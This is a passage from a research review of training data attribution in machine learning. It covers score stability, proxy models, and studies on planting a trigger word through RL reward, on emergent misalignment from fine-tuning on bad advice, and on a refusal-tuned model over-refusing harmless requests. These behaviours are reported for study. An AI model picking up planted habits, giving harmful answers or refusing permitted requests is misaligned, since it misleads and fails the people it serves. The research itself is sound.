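*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why long runs are difficult. It studies methods that follow the recorded course of training, and divides their errors into three sources. First, the formula may not match the actual training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimiser. Second, the formula treats the effect of removing training data as linear. Third, computers round numbers and don't always repeat a calculation exactly, though these errors were small.

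To measure the other two, they took one example out of a single training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the change in loss with the prediction. Many methods assume plain gradient descent (SGD), while most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. These are the rank correlations between predictions and actual changes for models trained with AdamW:

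| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but much of the error remained at the higher learning rates. Each step adds an error from the straight-line approximation, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over the steps after the removal. Lowering the learning rate reduces this error but also trains a different model. MAGIC already differentiates through the actual optimiser, so an optimiser mismatch can't explain the failure over the whole run, but the accumulated approximation error may.

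Shorter stretches of training gave much better results. For the larger model, the researchers in *MathaMAGICal* started from saved checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks of text, and scored only those steps. Each block holds 512 tokens. They then removed a random 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, 48 times per window:

| Stage of learning | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS over eight queries |
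|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

A plain product of gradients at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two larger-model windows where the researchers tried it. MAGIC's LDS also fell as windows got longer. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, it was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also lowered the LDS, but the researchers often changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they don't name either as the main cause.

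These checks all kept the starting state and data order fixed, so they apply only within a single run. Between runs, the rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated. The researchers scored identical blocks in four windows of the smaller model that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.010 to 0.091. Between seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Similar windows with a large batch, damping or a different optimiser had an LDS of 0.84 to 0.99, so most of the disagreement probably arose because the same block had different effects in different runs, rather than from errors in the estimates.

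Averaging could recover a ranking for the recipe, if one exists. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all runs share and an independent part specific to the run. If single runs correlate at ρ, then two separate averages over K runs correlate at

Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.08, the highest value between seeds, each average would need to include 46 runs to reach a correlation of 0.8, and if ρ is 0, no number of runs would be enough.

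### Groups of data as the unit of a finding

Results for the data groups in *MathaMAGICal* were more repeatable. The paper compared each group's share of the data with its share of the 5% of blocks scored most helpful and the 5% scored most harmful. Before the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.83 times as common among the most helpful blocks as in the data overall, and 2.63 times as common among the most harmful. The figures were 2.13 and 2.15 for single facts, and 0.22 and 0.23 for web text. The patterns were similar with other seeds, batch sizes and optimisers.

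This finding shows only that these blocks repeatedly had large effects in one direction or the other. Both groups were over-represented at both ends, and their average scores were close to zero and changed sign between windows. The researchers used deletion to test the separate question of whether a group helps on balance.

They returned to the larger model's checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes. Each deletion had three seeds:

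| Data removed | Test problems solved, by seed | Average | Difference from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −148 |
| Single facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 | −22 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 | −9 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 | −4.3 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 | +15 |
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 | |

The four arithmetic groups ranked in the same order by how much removing them hurt the model as by how over-represented they were among the most helpful blocks. Four groups would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. Worked examples share the test's format, so removing them may have taken away practice with the format as well as the arithmetic. Removing any arithmetic group also lowered the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 42.9%, while random removal left it unchanged. The model still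 solved 17.7 fewer problems without single facts than without verbal procedures, though the share of arithmetic was the same in both cases. The gain from removing web text may come entirely from raising the share of arithmetic to 57.1%.

All three seeds started from one checkpoint, so their close agreement doesn't show what would happen if the model were trained again from scratch. Three versions of the smaller model, including one first trained on web text and one first trained on code, provide some evidence. Removing worked examples reduced the score to zero in all three. Removing single facts lowered the score by 7 to 16.5 problems, though each of these figures comes from only two or three seeds.

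Grouping made less difference in a study of models that make predictions from tables. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a small model of this kind on 5,000 artificial tasks. A generator recorded how it had made each task, for example whether it had removed values or added a misleading shortcut. The researchers compared scores across seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then added up by origin:

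| Method | Rank correlation, single tasks | Rank correlation, by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The study's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 for the first row, but either pair of numbers shows the same modest gain. Different checkpoints may also agree more closely than fully separate runs would, and the averages don't distinguish the two.

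Single tasks were far more stable here than single blocks in *MathaMAGICal*, and several differences could explain it. Each task came up about 24 times during training, so the effects of its exact position could average out. The measured quantity was also an average over 22 data sets. Finally, the influence functions described the trained model, whereas MAGIC's scores also reflect the chance details of a particular training run.

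Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. Bouadi and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks that each method scored highest, then retrained the model. With the influence function, this lowered performance by 0.008 more than removing random tasks did, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With TRAK, the difference was only 0.001. Representation similarity's scores had a correlation of 0.70 between runs, but removing its top tasks hurt performance less than removing random ones.

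Reporting results only by group can also omit real differences between the group's members. Among tasks with a misleading shortcut, removing those with the highest influence scores lowered performance by 0.043, while removing a random selection from the same group lowered it by 0.016. In *MathaMAGICal*, by contrast, a similar ranking within a group would probably have been useless for the next run.

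### When the model writes its own training data

Repeating a training run is harder to define in reinforcement learning. In a common form called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward function rates them, and training raises the probability of those that did better than the others. These responses are the training examples, so a second run with a new seed trains on different examples. Its weights then change differently, and its later responses come from a different model.

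Two runs are unlikely to generate exactly the same response, even before their weights diverge. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.9, it has about one chance in 38,000 of writing that response again. A contribution is an average over seeds, but most of those runs won't contain a given generated response, so it can't be removed from them. Deleting a response within one run is also ambiguous. The later responses can be kept as recorded or generated again by the changed model, and these two methods measure different effects. Another run can still share the prompts, the reward rule and broad kinds of response.

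Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in this setting with a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association, and then some responses containing "QZXBT" received extra reward during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps. After training, three models that differed only in random seed gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

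Methods that scored whole training steps found the rewarded responses at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking the steps by gradient size, with no reference to the habit, worked about as well. Both approaches mainly distinguished between steps where the model learned something and steps where it didn't.

Nautiyal then scored individual responses and asked how often one with the planted word ranked above one without it, after adjusting for how probable the model found each response. Guessing gives 0.5:

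| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The direction of the gradient appeared to carry no information with seed 0, but appeared more informative than its size with seed 1. Even without changing the seed, sampling new responses from the seed-1 checkpoint lowered the score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The confidence interval for the first score, 0.548 to 0.700, reflected only variation within one set of responses, so it didn't show how much the score could change with a new set.

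The logs didn't include the text of the original responses, so Nautiyal scored new ones generated from a saved checkpoint. His results therefore show how unstable such scores are, but they don't directly test whether attribution can find the responses from which the model originally learned the habit.

Group-level effects were again more consistent. In a closely related earlier set-up, removing all the specially rewarded responses and retraining lowered the rate of the planted answer by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses changed nothing on any seed. On all three seeds, the gradient of the planted word itself also matched a target built from real responses, although a single made-up word is unusually easy to locate.

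### Does fine-tuning from shared weights help?

Scores may be more stable between fine-tuning runs than between runs from scratch, because fine-tuned models usually start from the same pretrained weights. If training moves them only a little from that starting point θ₀, each example's gradient stays close to its value there. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step on z then has the effect

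change in f ≈ −η ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ₀).

This formula includes neither the seed nor the data order, so every run would give the same ranking. Fine-tuning also tends to use low learning rates and few steps, and Deng and colleagues found the straight-line approximation most accurate under those conditions.

Several results suggest that scores hold better when training starts from shared or already trained weights. Nguyen and colleagues got lower p-values when runs shared their starting weights. Ilyas and Engstrom could make training smooth by starting from a partly trained model. Vary and colleagues measured much less training noise in their fine-tuned language models than in image networks trained from scratch. Seed-to-seed agreement was 0.75 to 0.85 in the fine-tuned models covered in the next section.

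These results don't isolate the shared starting weights as the cause, so that explanation remains a hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks from random starting points in the results above, and the other comparisons also change the task, the model or the amount of training. *MathaMAGICal* provides a partial counterexample. Its four windows with nearly unrelated rankings started from the same weights and used the same blocks. They differed in recipe as well as seed, and the model was in the middle of learning a new skill, but they show that sharing a starting point doesn't guarantee stable rankings.

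A direct test would be to fine-tune two sets of models on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of steps. The first set would start from one pretrained model and use several fine-tuning seeds. The second would start from several pretrained models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. If shared weights matter, the scores should agree more within the first set than across the second. The second set is also the relevant one for a developer who plans to repeat pretraining, since scores that agree only because every run started from the same weights may change when those weights do.

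## Do scores from one model apply to another?

A proxy model is a model, usually a smaller one, on which researchers compute attribution scores for use on another model. They do this mainly to reduce computation. A gradient method has to process every text in the training data, and the work per text grows with the number of weights. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) estimate the computation needed to score 80 million blocks of text with TRAK. Training a model with 8 billion weights and scoring the texts with it would take about 82 times as much computation as doing the same with a model of 125 million weights. For the larger model, scoring would take 3.5 times as much computation as training.

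In other cases a proxy is the only option. An outsider can't compute gradients on a commercial model that only returns answers, and a developer choosing data for a future model doesn't have that model yet.

Even perfect scores from one model can be wrong for another. The regression from the first section fits y = wx to A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 1), so its line must pass through the origin. A slightly larger model, y = wx + b, can also move its line up or down. Let the measured quantity be the prediction at x = 1. These are the actual contributions:

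| Example | Contribution in y = wx | Contribution in y = wx + b |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1/6 | +1/2 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | −1/30 | −1/2 |

B has the largest effect in the smaller model and none in the larger one. The smaller model has only one adjustable number, so fitting B at x = 2 also changes its prediction at x = 1, while the larger model can fit B without changing that prediction. Language models of different sizes may differ in a similar way. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence functions picked out more abstract connections in larger models.

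### Comparing whole data sets

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether the effects of training data carry over between models of different sizes by training models of several sizes on the same ten data sets. Six data sets came from different sources, such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown files. Selection algorithms produced the other four, one of which contained the texts expected to hurt performance most. The reference model had 760 million weights, and the smaller proxy models had as few as 40 million. Training the smallest proxies took 370 times less compute, partly because they also trained on less text.

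The researchers then measured every model's loss on six test sets. On four of them, the proxies' losses correlated strongly with the reference model's across the ten data sets. The correlations were weaker on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Even on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, small proxies' losses closely followed the reference model's, although these proxies were no more accurate than guessing.

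Agreement across ten such different data sets does not establish agreement on single examples. Suppose each document's effect has two parts. One depends on the document's source and is the same in both models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between sources. The other is specific to the document and independent in the two models, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the models' effects for single documents is then

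0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.01.

If we instead average over 10,000 documents from each source, the standard deviation of the specific part falls to 0.01, and the correlation becomes

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99.

Two models could therefore rank sources almost identically but give unrelated rankings of the documents within a source. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses on individual test questions, which agreed for most of HellaSwag but less well for SQuAD. But those comparisons used the same ten training sets, so they provide no evidence about single training documents.

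In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 data sets that were more alike, many of them versions of the same few web collections with different filters or mixtures. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination of size and data set. For each pair of data sets, they checked whether the one that gave better test accuracy in a small model also did so at 1 billion weights. Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better data set in about 80% of pairs (a Kendall's tau of about 0.6), compared with 50% for guessing.

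Some of the errors probably come from noise in the 1-billion-weight models. For some data sets, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds at that size was as high as two percentage points. At two points, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar data sets. Some reversals may also be real, because one data set is better for small models and the other for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends for two data sets cross, but found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. Extrapolating from several model sizes could in principle predict real reversals, but none of the eight methods they tried did better for the same compute than ranking the data sets at one size.

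How well a small model predicts the ranking also depends on the test and how performance is measured. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used. For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, only partly trained versions of the largest models, which have 1 billion weights, predicted the ranking better than chance. On two programming tests, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead improved the small models' decisions from near chance to about 80% correct. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

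### The learning rate can reverse the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every data set at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers normally tune the settings to the data, so the best data set under fixed settings may not be the best after tuning. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 million weights on either a standard web data set or a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The standard version did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

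They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the test loss changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²c,

where a is the product of the training and test gradients, and c is the curvature of the test loss in the direction of the training gradient. Suppose one data set has a = 3 and c = 40, and another has a = 2 and c = 10. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.028 and the second by 0.0195. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by only 0.10 and the second by 0.15.

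Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 data sets with three kinds of proxy, which had 70 to 125 million weights. Their target was a larger GPT-2 model, which they tuned separately for each data set. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three proxies.

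Magnusson and colleagues asked which data set is better with fixed settings, while Wang and colleagues asked which is better when each has its own best settings. Neither group trained a target model with more than about 1 billion weights.

Gradient-similarity methods such as TracIn estimate the first term in the formula, ηa, for single examples. Lower learning rates might therefore also make attribution scores agree better between models. Wang and colleagues compared only whole data sets, so this remains untested.

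### Testing borrowed scores by retraining

A more direct test is to compute scores for single examples on a proxy and measure the scores' LDS using retrained copies of the target model. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. TRAK scores from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks roughly a thousand times smaller still reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than a thousand times smaller than the target.

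These conditions are favourable because all the networks were versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in width. The researchers also scaled the training settings so that networks of different widths could share one recipe.

As in the earlier comparison of attribution methods, similar test results don't guarantee similar rankings. If two sets of predictions have correlations of 0.21 and 0.19 with the same results, the correlation between the two sets could mathematically be anywhere from −0.92 to almost 1. Khaddaj and colleagues show some test images for which networks of different sizes shared many top-scoring training images, but they don't quantify the overlap.

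The proxy's size mattered more for choosing training text than for comparing whole data sets. The researchers used TRAK scores from proxy language models with 125 to 760 million weights to select data for a target model with 760 million. Every selection gave better results than random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, but the improvement began to shrink when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's. In the comparison of whole data sets, proxies with 1/175 of the reference model's compute still gave strong correlations.

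Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, changed the architecture as well as the size. They considered an outsider who has the training data but may not know how the target model is built. They trained various proxies on that data, computed TRAK scores and measured the LDS on 50 retrained copies of the target. The three targets were ResNet-9, which told cats from dogs, a six-layer Music Transformer, which generated piano music, and GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

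| Target model | Proxy model | Weights relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer | Same, six layers | 1 | 0.46 |
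| Music Transformer | Three layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer | Nine layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 for children's stories | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should be from the same architecture family as the target, and that this matters more than the proxy's size. The results for the deeper ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 support this, because the two models have almost the same number of weights but very different LDS values. But ResNet-18 is also a ResNet, and it did worse than a TinyResNet with 1.5% of the target's weights. Adding three layers to the Music Transformer also lowered the LDS by more than a third. So the family alone isn't enough to choose a good proxy.

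A low value in the table could also mean that TRAK gives poor scores for the proxy itself. To find out, the researchers could retrain ResNet-18 on the same subsets and compare TRAK's scores for ResNet-18 with the results. If the LDS were still about 0.10, the scores would be the problem. If it were much higher, the low value in the table would probably come from a difference in how ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 respond to the data.

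Two models can give similar outputs and still produce different attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve proxies through distillation, which trains a proxy to imitate the target's outputs and is possible for an outsider who can query the target. The proxies' outputs moved closer to the target's, but the LDS hardly changed. For ResNet-18, for example, it rose from 0.099 to 0.105.

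The same researchers found that proxies don't need to be trained on the data. TRAK scores from the original GPT-2, before any fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text, had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. TRAK scores from networks with random weights also did better than chance. Some of the information in the scores must therefore come from the examples, the architecture and, for GPT-2, earlier training. This part of the scores can be similar for two models even if they learned different things from the data.

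### The same bad advice in different models

The most detailed evidence about language models concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* which training examples cause this and whether they are the same for every model. They trained on 5,900 examples from each of three data sets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education.

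Most of their experiments used OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning, they asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted answers below 3 as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's answers were rated aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after training on the bad career advice.

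To compute the scores, the researchers took several answers to each question and weighted their gradients by how far each rating was above or below the average for that question. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English, then largely cancel out. They compared this combined gradient with the gradient of each training example, either directly or with the EK-FAC curvature correction. They then removed examples according to their scores and retrained, with twelve runs for each filtered data set. These are the approximate results for career advice:

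| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | Barely changed |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard, the safety classifier from the earlier test on hidden unsafe examples, classified all the advice as harmful, but its finer ratings predicted the effect of removing examples much less well than the attribution scores did. The most influential examples included advice to a would-be software operations engineer to focus only on HTML and CSS. A suggestion that an experienced analyst take a beginner's spreadsheet course was among the least influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher attribution scores, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than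 selecting them by influence.

Training on only the 20% of examples with the lowest influence scores still produced a misaligned model, even though removing those examples from the full data made misalignment worse. Their milder advice presumably dilutes the effect of the worse advice in the rest of the data.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with about 1 to 14 billion weights. All of them became misaligned after training on the bad advice. In each model, removing the most influential 20% of examples gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential 20%. But the most influential examples often differed between models. The rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the career and education advice. Between seeds of the same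 model, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.85.

Noise in the scores accounts for some of the disagreement. To estimate how much, we can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities, which is the correction that Vary and colleagues adapted for the LDS. A model's reliability here is the correlation between its scores from different seeds. For an observed correlation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.8 in both models,

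corrected correlation = 0.45 / √(0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

If noise were the only difference between the models, the observed correlation would have been about 0.8, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap. The correction also can't make a negative correlation positive. It is rough, because it applies a formula for ordinary correlations to rank correlations and assumes that all models are equally reliable. If one of the two models had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected value would be 0.71.

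### Filtering with another model's scores

Paulo and colleagues compared the effects of the data as well as the scores by filtering one model's training data with another model's scores and retraining. They removed either the least or the most influential 20% of the data and measured the gap between the resulting misalignment rates. For OLMo on career advice, the gap was almost 15 points with its own scores. Scores from most other models also produced a gap, but a smaller one. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B.

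Each of the three models generally responded most to filtering with its own scores, which is evidence that the effects of training examples differ between models. If the effects were the same and only the accuracy of the scores differed, the most accurate scores should work best for every model. Chance errors from one training run are unlikely to explain the pattern, because they wouldn't help predict the results of twelve new runs. Errors that recur whenever the same model is trained wouldn't help either, unless they happened to match real effects.

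Scores didn't reliably transfer better between models of the same family. Some models got better results with scores from another family than with scores from a different-sized model in their own. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the model with 14 billion weights worked best on the one with 7 billion, but they produced only about half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did. Transfer between two models could also work better in one direction than in the other, with no simple relationship to size. Someone who wants to use a small model as a proxy for a large one therefore has to test that pair in that direction.

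Scores from another model sometimes work better than a model's own. When Luo and colleagues used scores from OLMo2-1B to choose examples to rewrite for three other models, the effects were sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than with the target model's own scores.

Paulo and colleagues used only examples of bad advice in their main experiments. Scores from different models might agree more on a mixture of good and bad advice, because the large difference between the two groups would mostly determine the rankings. In a separate test with equal amounts of each, OLMo's EK-FAC scores were good at distinguishing bad advice from good, though WildGuard was better. The researchers didn't report correlations between models for that mixture. A proxy that is good enough for finding the bad advice in mixed data could still be poor at identifying which bad advice matters most.

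The influence scores may also have differed between models partly because the models gave different answers to the test questions. The researchers computed influence from answers that the misaligned models generated, so the scores may measure influence on different answers in different models. Scoring one fixed set of answers in every model would remove that difference. If the correlations between models then rose towards 0.8, the different answers would explain most of the disagreement. If they stayed near 0.45, the estimated effects of the same examples on the same answers would differ between models, and retraining could show whether those differences were real.

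## Do scores hold for other prompts and other users?

Testing a new prompt doesn't require another training run, unlike testing a new seed or a larger model. Once a developer has trained models with and without an example, the models can answer any prompt, and the example's effect may differ between prompts. The same applies to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In the influence formula from the first section, the inverse curvature H⁻¹ and the training gradient ∇L(z) estimate how the weights would move without example z, and neither depends on the prompt. For a given model, any difference between the scores for two prompts therefore comes from ∇f, the sensitivity of the measured quantity to the weights.

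### Same weights, different behaviour

The task surrounding a question can change a model's answer. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to choose between pairs of countries, for example which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices differed significantly in 111 of 300 combinations of model, trait and pair of contexts, when chance alone would produce about 15. In a second experiment, the models weighed outcomes against each other, such as lives saved in different regions. The implied exchange rates changed between contexts by a median factor of 2.47.

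Trhlik and colleagues didn't trace any of these choices to training data. Their results show that a behaviour measured in one context may not appear in another, but they don't show whether the same training examples matter in both.

The decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text, also affects the measured quantity. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to each of two equally common prompts. It gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.90 on one prompt and 0.51 on the other. Removing example X lowers the 0.90 to 0.60, and removing example Y lowers the 0.51 to 0.49. The developer can either sample answers according to their probabilities or always use the more probable one:

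| Example removed | Fall in harmful answers with sampling | Fall when the model always gives the more probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15 points | 0 points |
| Y | 1 point | 50 points |

X matters more under one rule and Y under the other, although each removal has the same effect on the probabilities under both rules. Always choosing the more probable answer also causes a problem for gradient methods. The answer changes only when a probability crosses 0.5, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and these methods have to use a substitute such as the probability itself.

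Giving a model tools can completely remove a training document's effect on its answers. Suppose a model learned the date of a battle from a single document. A model trained without that document gets the date wrong from memory, but with a search tool it may find the date as easily as the original model does. In that case, if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the document's contribution is 1 without the tool and 0 with it.

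### Loss, rate or direction

Even with the prompt and decoding rule fixed, researchers can measure a behaviour in several ways. They usually use the loss on a fixed response, which is easy to differentiate but depends on one wording. Suppose one training example raises the probability of a specific harmful reply from one in a million to ten in a million. This lowers the loss on that reply by 2.3 but adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the overall rate of harmful answers. Another example could double that overall rate from 10% to 20% through other wordings without changing the loss on that reply.

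Measuring the rate in sampled answers avoids this problem. A judge's rating isn't differentiable, but the average rating is. If p(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its rating, then

gradient of the average rating = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y).

Because ∇p = p∇log p, researchers can sample answers, weight the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its rating, and average the results, without differentiating the judge. Subtracting a constant from all the ratings can reduce the noise, and it doesn't change the expected result because the probabilities always add up to 1. Paulo and colleagues used a version of this method in their study of bad advice.

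Sampling works poorly for rare behaviour. Paulo and colleagues collected 440 answers per model, so a behaviour that occurs in one answer in a thousand would have only a 36% chance of appearing at least once. If it doesn't appear, the scores contain no direct information about it.

A third option is to measure a concept inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction v in the space of activations that tends to correspond to a trait, such as malice. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues use the strength of the activations along this direction as the measured quantity:

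f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) stands for the activations on query x. They insert the gradient of this number into the usual influence formula, so the score estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept on that query.

They illustrate the difference with a reply about revenge, in which the fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon but also mentioned identity verification and privacy. The standard loss-based measure ranked groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences as the most influential, while the malice direction gave the top ranks to groups about topics such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one chosen reply, but it shows how using a fixed response can lead the search to training data related to the response's incidental content.

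The researchers also tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless and half was bad, with the bad examples including insecure code and maths answers with mistakes. They then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how malicious the answers were. Removing examples by concept-based score changed the ratings more predictably than removing them by loss-based score on all four data sets. This test favours the concept-based scores, because the judge rates the same trait that the direction represents. For someone studying a particular reply, scores based on that reply's loss might still be more useful.

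On three of the four data sets, the correlation between the concept-based and loss-based scores was only 0.37 to 0.45. The two methods used the same models, training examples and type of curvature correction, so most of the disagreement probably comes from what each one measures. The bad advice experiments in the previous section found similar correlations between different models, though the comparison is rough because the data sets differ. But half of the examples here were harmless, which should have raised the correlation if both methods had separated them cleanly from the bad half.

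*Concept Influence* also derives two faster methods by leaving out parts of the formula. Without the curvature and the gradients with respect to the weights, what remains is approximately

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y is the training response to prompt x and y′ is the response the model would have given before training. This measures how much further the training response lies in the direction of the concept. Leaving out y′ as well gives v · a(x, y), which the researchers call a vector filter. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the difference and 57 with the filter.

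The filter did best on ordinary assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as using all of them (67), with a malice score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But when the bad data was maths mistakes, the filter sometimes missed the harmful examples. It measures how strongly a training text expresses a concept such as malice, not how the model would behave if it hadn't trained on that text. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, even if training on many of them can make a model behave worse.

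A concept can also be active without affecting the answer. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied refusals in a 3-billion-weight Llama model. One internal feature it examined responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. On the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, the model refused 32.0% of the time, below a baseline of 42.9%. A training example could therefore strengthen the feature without making the model more likely to refuse.

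Whether a whole training set appears to have helped can even depend on the measure. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 200 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Its average correctness, measured by the probability of starting a reply with "I can't", rose from 0.812 to 0.843. When another language model judged the generated answers, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.795, because the fine-tuned model also refused many harmless requests. The comparison is imperfect because the judge scored answers to only 200 of the 5,000 prompts, and the probabilities are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the model gives "I can't" a very low probability even on prompts that it refuses.

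### Another sample of prompts

Researchers usually want to know about a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and can test only a sample. Habibi and colleagues measured how much their results depend on the sample. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt in the sample, record the strength of 75 internal features and the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't".
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-probability from the features. Its 75 coefficients, W, summarise when the model tends to refuse.
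3. Take one training step on a single example, repeat the measurements, and estimate the change in the coefficients, ΔW.
4. Give the example the score ΔW · W. The score is positive if the step strengthens the existing pattern of coefficients, and negative if it weakens it.

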